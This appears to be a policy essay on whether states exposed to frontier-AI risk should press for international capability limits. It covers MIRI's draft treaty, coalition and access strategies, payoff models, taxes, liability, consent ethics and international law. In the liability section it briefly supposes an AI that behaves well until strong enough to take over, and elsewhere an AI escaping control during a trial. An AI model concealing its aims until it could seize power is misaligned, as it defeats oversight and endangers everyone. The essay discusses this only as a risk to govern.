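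Dependence can't explain why states that defied the United States asked for access. The signatories in Paris and the 79 supporters of the Russian resolution all took positions that the United States opposed, and over 70 states want to negotiate on autonomous weapons despite American resistance. If fear of retaliation had been the main reason they didn't ask for limits on dangerous models, some of them should have used these occasions to do so. The simplest explanation is that many governments, especially in poorer countries, want access more than they want limits. That preference would be sensible for a country that expects AI to make it much healthier or richer and thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

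The main objection to treating these texts as evidence of what such states want is that other people wrote them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that developing countries are among the most exposed to AI-assisted biological and cyber threats but barely feature in plans for governing frontier AI, except as recipients of benefits. The negotiation of the only binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, supports this. According to Schwab and colleagues, 11 countries from outside the Council helped negotiate it, and none was African or from South or Southeast Asia. The treaty doesn't mention loss of control or mass-casualty weapons. Ryan wants the most exposed states to help set the standards for testing, and they might make different demands if they did.

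### What a vote can reveal

A government's position depends on both how much risk it sees and how much it will accept, and its vote alone is not enough to infer either. A cautious government that thinks a new system is fairly safe may vote the same way as a risk-tolerant one that thinks the system is dangerous.

Positions that are hard to maintain are more informative about what governments want. The EU has kept binding duties on developers despite American lobbying and complaints from its own companies, so it probably values them. A vote for a declaration with no obligations is much weaker evidence. The most useful evidence would be a choice between a capability limit and something else governments want, such as guaranteed access to the best models, but no UN vote or summit has yet offered that choice.

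## From preferring a strict limit to pressing for one

A government may want a stricter limit on AI and still decide not to ask for one. The limit might deprive its people of more than premise 4 allows, or the government might expect to lose more than it gains by campaigning for the limit.

### What a strict limit would cost

How much people would give up under a limit depends on how governments design it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that is far stricter than any existing law but would let people go on using the AI they already have. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties and a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval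 and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale but let anyone keep running R1.

States without frontier developers would mostly lose future benefits, possibly for decades, since MIRI thinks the halt might have to last that long. The draft makes exceptions for specialised systems, such as those that drive cars. If specialised models can find most of the cures Bostrom hopes for, a halt would harm the sick and the poor much less than if the cures require superintelligence.

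A cruder limit could harm these states more and protect them less. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a US bill to stop the construction of data centres. According to Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, it would also restrict chip exports. Existing models need data centres too, so a Kenyan hospital might struggle to get enough computing power for AI that nobody considers dangerous. Taiwan and South Korea would lose many of their chip customers. Under MIRI's draft, factories could go on making chips and companies could run existing models on them in monitored buildings. Chip sales would probably still fall, because much of today's investment depends on the expectation of better models.

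A later halt would let people keep better systems. But MIRI warns that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. The treaty would then no longer leave everyone with the best AI available, which would make premise 4 harder to defend.

### The ranking of powers and the risks of enforcement

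A halt might also preserve the current ranking of powers. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant power or influence over AI development might join later. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The French company Mistral would have to give up trying to catch up with the leading AI developers. A French government that fears domination by a superpower might not be reassured by a treaty run by the United States and China.

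But the halt would stop the leaders too. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht argued that an equal pause in frontier development would affect the United States and China unequally. America leads at the frontier, while China is spreading AI through its economy and catching up in chipmaking, both of which it could continue during a pause. Leicht expects Washington to refuse a pause unless China also slows those efforts, which would be hard to verify. The same reasoning suggests that Germany and Japan, which have strong manufacturers but no frontier developer, could improve their position during a halt. Taiwan might lose some of its importance if Chinese chipmakers caught up.

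Enforcement has its own dangers. According to MIRI's *Summary*, countries could impose sanctions on a state developing superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but that those worried enough to stop their own developers would probably be worried enough to stop foreign ones.

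Even a small chance of war could outweigh the benefit of the limit. In the earlier example, the limit raises the expected result for the state without a frontier developer from −31 to +3 per person, a gain of 34. If a war over enforcement would leave that state 500 per person worse off, a 7% chance of war would cancel the gain.

The monitoring would also have to expand over time or lose its effect. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring a halt requires, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. MIRI estimates that the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better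 algorithms, which would affect universities in Canada and India as well as companies in California.

Some limits would harm exposed states much less. Leicht considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to apply, because AI already exceeds people at some tasks and a dangerous system could still be bad at others. But Leicht has some sympathy for a ban on closed loops of recursive self-improvement inside AI companies, because such loops would be too fast for governments to monitor. People in Malawi would keep every existing model under this ban, and would still get better ones as human researchers developed them. In another interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht says that a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

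### The coalition proposal

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China agreeing to lead. The most ambitious plan for other states tries to work without that agreement. Amadori co-wrote it, and Leicht attributes it to the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. It builds on the argument in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that most middle powers have no good way to survive a race and so share an interest in preventing superintelligence. Under the plan, participating states would put pressure on any country that refused inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft.

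Coalition members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance which penalty followed which breach, and act together so that no single member bore all the retaliation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

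The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to confront a superpower. As more countries joined, those that stayed out would lose more trade. The hope is that a superpower would eventually join to avoid isolation, leaving its rival with little choice but to follow. Under the plan, the coalition must form early, because a superpower that expected to have superintelligence soon might put up with almost any embargo.

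The population requirement is harder to meet than the GDP requirement. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of world GDP but less than 10% of the world's people. The EU and India alone would narrowly meet both requirements. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous developing countries, and most such governments have so far asked for more access to AI.

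Members would also have to give up benefits before they gained anything. Suppose the coalition can't succeed without the exposed state in the earlier example. If that state joins and the coalition wins, its expected result is +3. If it joins and the superpowers carry on anyway, it loses the new system's benefits but still faces the 5% risk, for an expected result of −50. If it stays out, its expected result is −31. Joining is worthwhile only if the coalition has a better than 36% chance of success, and American or Chinese retaliation would raise that threshold.

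### Leicht's objections and the problem of free-riding

Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what stopping a superpower would take, and considers that a reason to give up the attempt. The plan has "no off-ramps", so a country couldn't back out halfway without harm, and it offers "great rewards for defection". Leicht also doubts gentler methods would work. If the EU's AI Act became a real burden, a frontier developer could ask the US government to intervene, and European governments already fear American retaliation.

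The problem of defection would exist even if every government wanted the limit, because a lower risk of extinction benefits every state, including those that did nothing to reduce it. A state could therefore enjoy the benefit and leave the burden to others, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose ten equal states would each gain 34 per person from a limit, as in the earlier example. Each state that presses for it raises the chance of success by five percentage points, but loses 5 per person through retaliation and poorer access to AI. The table shows the expected result per person for one of the ten, compared with nobody pressing.

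| | The other nine press | The other nine don't |
|---|---|---|
| This state presses | 12 | −3.3 |
| This state stays out | 15.3 | 0 |

Staying out is better for the state whatever the others do. All ten reason the same way, so none of them presses and each gets 0, although each would have got 12 if all had pressed.

The trade restrictions in the coalition plan could change this. If the other nine have joined and their restrictions make an outsider lose more than 3.3 per person, joining becomes the better choice. But if nobody else has joined, staying out carries no penalty, and a state that presses alone still loses 3.3. The plan's entry threshold helps because a state that signs early loses nothing until enough others have signed.

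Such a coalition would still be fragile. If an outsider loses 4 from the restrictions, a member is only 0.7 better off than it would be outside, and the US government could tempt it away with any offer worth more than that. A country might also attract business by staying outside. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that a single state that refused to pause could become a "compute haven", where investors would build the data centres that other countries had banned.

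Amadori accepts that the United States could pressure the coalition's members one at a time, and that the first version of the plan didn't deal with this. He suggests heavy penalties for leaving, but thinks the coalition would ultimately depend on its members being convinced of the danger. It would be hard to bribe a government that expected superintelligence to end its independence even if everything else went well.

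The example supports Amadori's point about conviction. If the ten governments put the new system's risk above about 11.5%, instead of at 5%, the limit would be worth more than 100 per person to each of them. Raising the chance of success by five points would then be worth more than the cost of 5, and each state should press even if no other did. But the host should want the limit itself at any risk above 5.9%. If everyone agreed about the danger, the coalition would be most willing to press when the host already had reason to want the limit. The coalition would be useful mainly when its members were much more worried than the host states, and there is little sign of that so far.

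### Access, resilience and a joint project

Leicht argues that middle powers should focus on access to AI and on resilience, meaning defences against misuse, such as better cybersecurity. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly advise them to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Most of the protection from resilience goes to the country that pays for it, so free-riding is much less of a problem. But a better hospital system would not save a country from an AI system that had escaped everyone's control. Leicht's advice is therefore more convincing for cyberattacks and pandemics than for extinction.

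Tom Davidson's plan, published by Forethought, goes further in trading support for access. The United States, he notes, needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic help to stay ahead of China. He argues that allies should demand in return frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. He also wants them to buy shares in the developers, build data centres for them, and be willing to sell chips to China if Washington refuses. Later, allies might ask for "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

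Davidson thinks these countries should demand a pause only if the United States seemed about to dominate the world, and regards the pause as a stopgap. Davidson also thinks they should demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush other states. Davidson admits that this might mean permanently giving the AI a great deal of power, because a promise the US government could cancel wouldn't protect anyone.

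This strategy would raise the benefits that allies receive and could reduce the harm from domination, but it does little about loss of control. It might increase that risk by helping the leading country go faster. The strategy has also drawn criticism for depending on American goodwill. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks Leicht's version of the access strategy and argues that tying Europe's industry to American AI companies would leave Europe more dependent on them.

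*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, proposes that middle powers build frontier AI together. It argues that countries without their own frontier models must either rely on systems that a foreign government may cut off, or use less AI and fall behind. A shared project, it argues, would guarantee its members access. The United States did cut off access to such systems in June 2026, after the blueprint was published.

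The blueprint estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. It projects that by 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. Staying at the frontier would cost more, because a developer needs many experiments and several generations of models. Leicht, who likes the idea but doubts that it will happen, estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years. The project would have some advantages in recruitment, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China.

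If the project succeeded, its members would become host states. They would share in the profits, gain legal authority over a developer and probably have more influence over international rules. They would also have more to lose from a strict limit such as MIRI's draft, which would forbid the project's main activity. A joint project would make exposure less unequal, but it might not make anyone safer. Abecassis and colleagues promise responsible development, but *The Closing Window* warns that an agreement becomes harder to reach as AI development spreads to more places.

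### Which states have reason to press

Leicht's case is strongest for a chip supplier such as the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea. These states could slow the race by withholding equipment, chips or memory, as Leicht accepts. But doing so would be "economically suicidal", and Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection. Chip suppliers may not even want the limit. If a supplier gains as much from the new system as the host does, it should accept the 5% risk in the example, and so has little reason to stop the race.

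Their leverage is better suited to bargaining for access, or to helping the superpowers keep an agreement they have already made. MIRI's draft relies on tracking new chips from a few factories, so inspectors would need these countries' cooperation. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for funding proposals whose advisers include both Leicht and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, suggests that middle powers could also help check compliance as neutral parties. A Dutch government could accept that role without threatening Washington.

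For a large importer such as the European Union, the arguments for and against pressing for a limit are more evenly balanced. Size reduces the free-rider problem. If one state in the example could raise the chance of a limit by 20 points by itself, it would gain 6.8 per person from pressing and lose 5, so it should press even if nobody else did. The EU is also a market that developers would hate to lose. But the coalition plan would have Europeans give up American AI services for an uncertain result, which is hard to justify at a 5% risk. A narrower demand, such as a ban on unsupervised self-improvement, would require Europeans to give up less and might be easier for Americans to accept.

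Staying quiet is also worth less to a country that may lose access anyway. In the coalition example, the exposed state needed at least a 36% chance of success to justify joining. If it thought it had an even chance of losing access to the new system anyway, 18% would be enough. Every American restriction on foreign users therefore weakens Leicht's argument a little, because a country that expects to lose access gives up less by joining.

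India is a large importer too, and its population would make it the coalition's most valuable recruit. It could probably ask for a lot in return, including money, computing power and freedom to use existing models. Without such concessions, its interest in growth makes it an unlikely member, just as it made India an unlikely supporter of the 1.5°C limit.

A small poor state such as Malawi would lose little under a limit like MIRI's, at least at first, so premise 4 is more plausible there than in Taiwan or Singapore. But Malawi's support would hardly change the chance of success, and even a modest cut in foreign aid would outweigh the benefit of pressing. It has good reason to vote for a limit when voting carries little risk, and to let larger countries take the risks of sanctions. Leicht's alternative would not help it much either, since it has no chips, factories or large data centres to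 exchange for access. A coalition that had to include 20% of the world's population might have a reason to pay Malawi to sign.

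## Imposed risk as a reason for limits that bind everyone

A limit on AI that binds everyone also binds people in host states, who may be willing to take the risk, so it needs more justification than other states' preference for it. It could be justified because it makes the world as a whole better off, or because it is wrong to endanger people for someone else's gain, regardless of the overall balance of benefits and harms.

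### A cutoff for the whole world

Suppose a fifth of the world's people live in host states and gain 100 each from a new system, while everyone else gains 20. A catastrophe would cost each person 1,000. The average gain is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20, or 36, so the risk cutoff for the world is 36/1,036, or 3.5%. That is well below the hosts' 9.1% but above the other states' 2.0%.

If the system carries a 5% risk, the average person has an expected gain of about 34 and an expected loss of 50. The hosts would build it anyway, because they ignore the losses abroad. If the risk is 3%, the average person has an expected gain of about 35 and an expected loss of 30, so the world is better off with the system. The other states would still oppose it, because they would lose about 11 per person and they ignore the hosts' gains. Losses abroad therefore justify a stricter limit than the hosts would choose,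 but not one as strict as the other states want.

The case for overruling the hosts also weakens as the benefits spread. If people outside the host states gained 80 each, the world's cutoff would be 7.7%, not far below the hosts' own.

The hosts would have reason to take too much risk even if they counted losses abroad. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which a catastrophe would hit every racer, and the race continues even when the risk is higher. Making the United States count Kenyan lives would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the country would still fear losing to China.

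### Taxes and damages

The standard remedy for an external cost is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1920. The government sets the tax equal to the harm that a little more of the activity does to others (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). In the dye factory example, a tax of $1,500 a day would lead the owner to close the factory when a day's production earns $1,000 and keep it open when production earns $2,000. An owner who cared only about profit would therefore make the right choice in both cases.

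A tax on a risky AI system would have to cover the net expected loss abroad. Four people live outside the host states for every person inside them. At a 3% risk, those four lose about 42 in total while the person in the host state gains 67, so the host would pay the tax and build the system. At a 5% risk, the tax would be about 124 and the host's gain only 45, so the host would not build it. If the tax covered the harm abroad without subtracting the benefits there, it would be 120 at a 3% risk and would block a system that makes the world better off.

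To set the tax, the government also needs to know the risk of catastrophe. Faivre and Cen count catastrophe among AI's external costs, but describe its probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative". A regulator who estimated the risk at 1% would charge nothing, because at that level people abroad gain on balance, and the tax would fail if the true risk were 5%.

No existing government has both the power and the motive to collect such a tax. The US Treasury could tax American developers, but it has little reason to charge them for endangering Kenyans. Faivre and Cen warn that if it did, companies might move to escape the tax, and the people at risk would receive nothing unless the law reserved the money for them.

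A government could instead make developers pay damages after a disaster. This avoids estimating the risk in advance, but it fails for the worst disasters. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a smaller catastrophe could still destroy the courts or bankrupt the company. If each death is valued at $10 million, the figure implied by Americans' behaviour, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. That is far more than any developer or insurer could pay, and a bankrupt company loses nothing more if the disaster gets worse.

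A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, suggests that when an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make the developer pay punitive damages for the larger risk. In a blog post for LawAI, Weil accepts that this wouldn't work for dangers that give no warning. If an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, there would be no earlier accident for a court to punish.

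Victims abroad would have further trouble collecting compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability rules confined to national territory are increasingly inadequate for AI, and outlines a global compensation system. Tran also sees a conflict between the cooperation such a system requires and rivalry among states.

Disagreement about the risk causes another problem. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that Pigouvian taxes don't produce the best outcome when beliefs about the risk differ and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. For example, a developer who thinks disaster is almost impossible will barely respond to a tax due only if disaster happens. In an earlier version, they add that limited liability makes such taxes hard to apply.

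Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator decide whether a system can be released to the public immediately or needs a restricted trial first. After a trial, the regulator would approve the system or withdraw it. This resembles a conditional capability limit, and it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to pay for the harm. But a trial can't protect people from a system that escapes during it, and an American regulator might count only American losses when judging the results.

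### Bargaining over the risk

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected by an external cost can sometimes settle the matter themselves. If the law makes clear who has the right to decide, and bargaining costs little, they will reach the outcome with the largest total gain. When the dye factory earns $1,000 a day and kills $1,500 worth of fish, villagers without a right to clean water can pay the owner $1,200 a day to close it. If they have that right, the owner can't afford to buy their permission to pollute. The factory closes in both cases, and the legal right determines only who pays.

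Suppose the exposed states had the right to forbid the 3% system. The hosts could buy their consent by raising the gain of each person in those states from 20 to about 31, and would still be better off than without the system. At a 5% risk, each person in the exposed states would need a gain of about 53. The payments would cost about 130 for each person in the host states, more than the 100 they gain, so no bargain is possible. Everyone can agree to a risk of at most 3.5%, with the hosts sharing the gain equally so that everybody receives 36.

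In practice, other countries would have to trust the hosts to pay. Most of the money would come from the new system's success, and a country that had just built superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to hold to its promise. Paying in advance would solve that problem, but the gains that would fund the payments wouldn't exist yet. Any of the almost 200 governments could also refuse to sign until it received a larger share.

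Bargaining is also unfair to people who have little money. If the hosts had the right to build whatever they liked, Malawians would have to pay them to stop, and could offer very little, however much they wanted to live. It therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide, and Coase's argument doesn't settle who should have it.

### Consent and a share in the gain

According to one moral argument, the people in danger have that right, because no one may expose others to a serious risk of death unless those people consent or receive a fair share of the resulting benefits. Most people outside the host states have not agreed to frontier AI development, and many may gain little from it. On this view, developers should stop, obtain consent, or share the benefits fairly.

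The principle forbids too much if it is applied strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the difficulty to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive through a town. Counting only chances above some threshold would avoid this, but Nozick saw no natural place to set the threshold, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

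Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two replies to the paralysis objection. One sets a threshold below which imposing a risk violates no right. The other allows people to override the right but requires them to compensate those affected. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection probably defeats the right unless someone can justify a threshold. A 5% chance of killing everyone would exceed any threshold most people would accept. A one in 100,000 chance is harder to judge, because it is far riskier than an ordinary drive but might come with a cure for cancer.

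The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson bases the exception on reciprocity. Drivers are allowed to endanger one another because each gets to drive. More generally, it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risks and benefits that works to that person's advantage. A Kenyan can't endanger Californians with a frontier model in return, so the advantage would have to come from using AI or from a share of the profits. In the example, people in exposed states benefit overall only if the risk is below 2.0% or the hosts share enough of the gain.

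#### The comparison with aviation

Aeroplanes also endanger people who never fly. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes a case in which ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being struck by falling debris. About ten will be hit, perhaps including an Amish farmer who would never board a plane. Most people still think air travel is permissible.

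Endörfer works within contractualism, the theory that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any rule that allowed it. Contractualists compare individuals' strongest objections and don't add up small objections from many people. They disagree about when to judge a risk. Some judge it in advance, when each person under the flight path has only a tiny complaint, so they allow flying. Others judge it by the expected result, which is that someone will lose an arm so that others can take holidays, and that person has a powerful complaint.

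Compensation can answer the second complaint. If $500,000 fully makes up for the injury, the airline could pay each victim that sum afterwards, or pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance. The two schemes have the same expected value, but Endörfer argues that the airline should pay the victims afterwards, because it would be callous to tell the injured farmer that 50 cents was enough compensation. If the debris killed people, no payment could make up for it, and he thinks planes should perhaps avoid flying over homes.

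For extinction, people can be compensated only for bearing the risk, as with the 50 cents. They can benefit from AI only before the disaster or if it never happens, so sharing AI's gains can make the risk worth taking in advance but can never compensate the victims. That supports a stricter rule for AI than for aviation. So does the size of the risk, since a 5% chance of death is 50,000 times the farmer's chance of being hit.

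But contractualism doesn't clearly support the strict limit that exposed states want. Endörfer's stricter version applies when someone is almost certain to be harmed. Falling debris meets that condition because the accidents are separate and ten million people are at risk, so someone will almost certainly be hit. A 5% risk of extinction doesn't meet it, since there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. The theory would therefore ground planes to save one farmer but could permit a 5% risk of killing everyone, which suggests that it isn't suited to risks that all people share.

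Judging the risk in advance doesn't favour the exposed states either. At a 5% risk, a person in a host state loses 45 if a limit blocks the system, and a person elsewhere loses 31 if it goes ahead. The person in the host state has the stronger complaint, so without any sharing the system would be allowed at risks up to about 5.7%, even though four times as many people object. People in exposed states could still reject a rule that denied them compensation the hosts could easily afford.

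#### When most people would gain

Defenders of AI development can answer that most people would gain on average, as they do from letting ambulances run red lights. Those ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians, but they save more people than they kill, and anyone may need one. If the new system's risk were 1%, people in exposed states would gain about 10 each on balance, and it would be hard to say that developers were sacrificing them for profit.

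At higher risks, the defence of building the system depends on the cures it would produce. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die from all causes in six or seven years. If the system saved more lives than that, and the cures reached poor countries, a simple count of lives would favour building it. But that count leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and the system, unlike an ambulance service, could cause human extinction.

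Even when a gamble favors someone, they can also object that nobody asked for their consent. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people fire a partly loaded gun at others' legs as long as they pay for any injuries. Even full payment wouldn't make this acceptable, because the shooter treats other people's bodies as something to use for a fee. The comparison is harsh, since AI developers don't aim at anyone, but it explains why some people want a vote on superintelligence even if they expect to benefit.

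### Votes and vetoes

Requiring everyone's consent would let the most cautious party decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if every resident could forbid every driver, the result would be "a society of stalemates". If each state could veto the new system, and one expected a gain of only 5 per person, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.5%. A state that expected to lose income from AI would veto even a perfectly safe system.

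Several of these rules lead to different limits in the same example.

| Rule | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| Host states decide | 9.1% |
| The strongest individual complaint decides | 5.7% |
| The average person must gain | 3.5% |
| Everyone must agree, and the hosts share the gain equally | 3.5% |
| A majority of the world's people decides | 2.0% |
| Every state has a veto, and one gains only 5 | 0.5% |

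One way to choose among them is to ask what people would want if they didn't know where they would be born. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would know the odds of being in each position and would choose the best average result. With a one-in-five chance of being born in a host state, they would choose 3.5%. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would instead make the worst position as good as possible. If that means giving the worst-placed country the best possible prospects, they would choose 2.0%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it doubtful that such thought experiments help much with actual risks, which are very different from not knowing one's place in society.

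People in every country could accept the 3.5% limit if the hosts shared the gain. Without sharing, a system with a 3% risk would benefit the hosts at the other countries' expense, and those countries could fairly complain even though the world as a whole gained. The asymmetry is therefore at least as good a reason to demand a share of the benefits as to demand a limit as low as 2.0%.

A veto can also keep a limit in place for too long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't say how it ends can generally end only if all its parties agree. One government could then block AI development after researchers had made it safe, and sick people everywhere would suffer as a result. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing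 the limit, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law already restricts what a state may allow on its territory. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms in the United States. Articles drafted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001 extend the duty to prevent cross-border harm to activities with a low probability of causing "disastrous" harm abroad. The articles never became a treaty, and they cover only harm through physical consequences, which may exclude some kinds of AI catastrophe. Under the articles, states should also seek a fair balance between the danger and the activity's benefits, which is closer to setting a cutoff for the whole world than to giving those exposed a veto.

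Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle comes from environmental law, but courts and treaties have extended it to public health. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that it now applies to dangerous technology in general.

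The right to life requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to avoid killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, so a threat doesn't have to be immediate. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious damage abroad that originates on their territory. If the same reasoning covers AI, the United States owes this duty to Kenyans as well as to Americans. To meet it, a government would have to assess the danger and pass laws on the licensing, operation and supervision of AI development.

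#### Causation and proof

The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. Critics say the principle can forbid almost anything, including regulation that might itself do harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, its best-known critic, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

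A state that complained about AI would probably have to prove the danger. In 2010, ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach doesn't shift the burden of proof to the state carrying out the activity. The European Court of Human Rights has in some cases required a "real and immediate risk", and people living near a Swiss power station lost because they couldn't show they were in serious and imminent danger. Developers and their governments hold most of the evidence about frontier models. Druzin and colleagues would prefer developers to prove safety before release, but they acknowledge that this reading of the law doesn't have enough international support.

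Waiting for better proof could be fatal, as Vanuatu's ambassador warned about climate change in 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." But a government worried about extinction by AI would have to rely on forecasts and laboratory tests, whereas the Trail tribunal could examine damaged crops and Vanuatu could measure the sea.

Causation would be hard to establish even after a smaller disaster. Thieves might copy an American model, modify it in a second country and use it to attack a third. A race between companies makes this harder, because one company's release may push its rivals to take risks. Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to hold the first company liable for what its rivals then do. The duty of prevention avoids some of these problems because it concerns a government's precautions, not the outcome. A host state could therefore comply by testing and licensing models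 carefully, without adopting the limit that exposed states want.

#### Enforcement

Human rights law binds governments, not companies, so a Kenyan couldn't use it to sue OpenAI directly. Druzin and colleagues see human rights tribunals as the most promising route, since it may be hard to find another court with jurisdiction. But the United States doesn't accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the treaty the committee oversees. Both countries can also veto any UN Security Council attempt to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

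A treaty would settle what the duty requires, but not how to enforce it. Finke assumes that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, unless signatories gained the technical means to shut down one another's development. Exposed states may do better by using the law to get information, as Ireland did in its case over Sellafield. Kenya could ask the United States for the results of safety tests and for a say in what happens when a model fails them.
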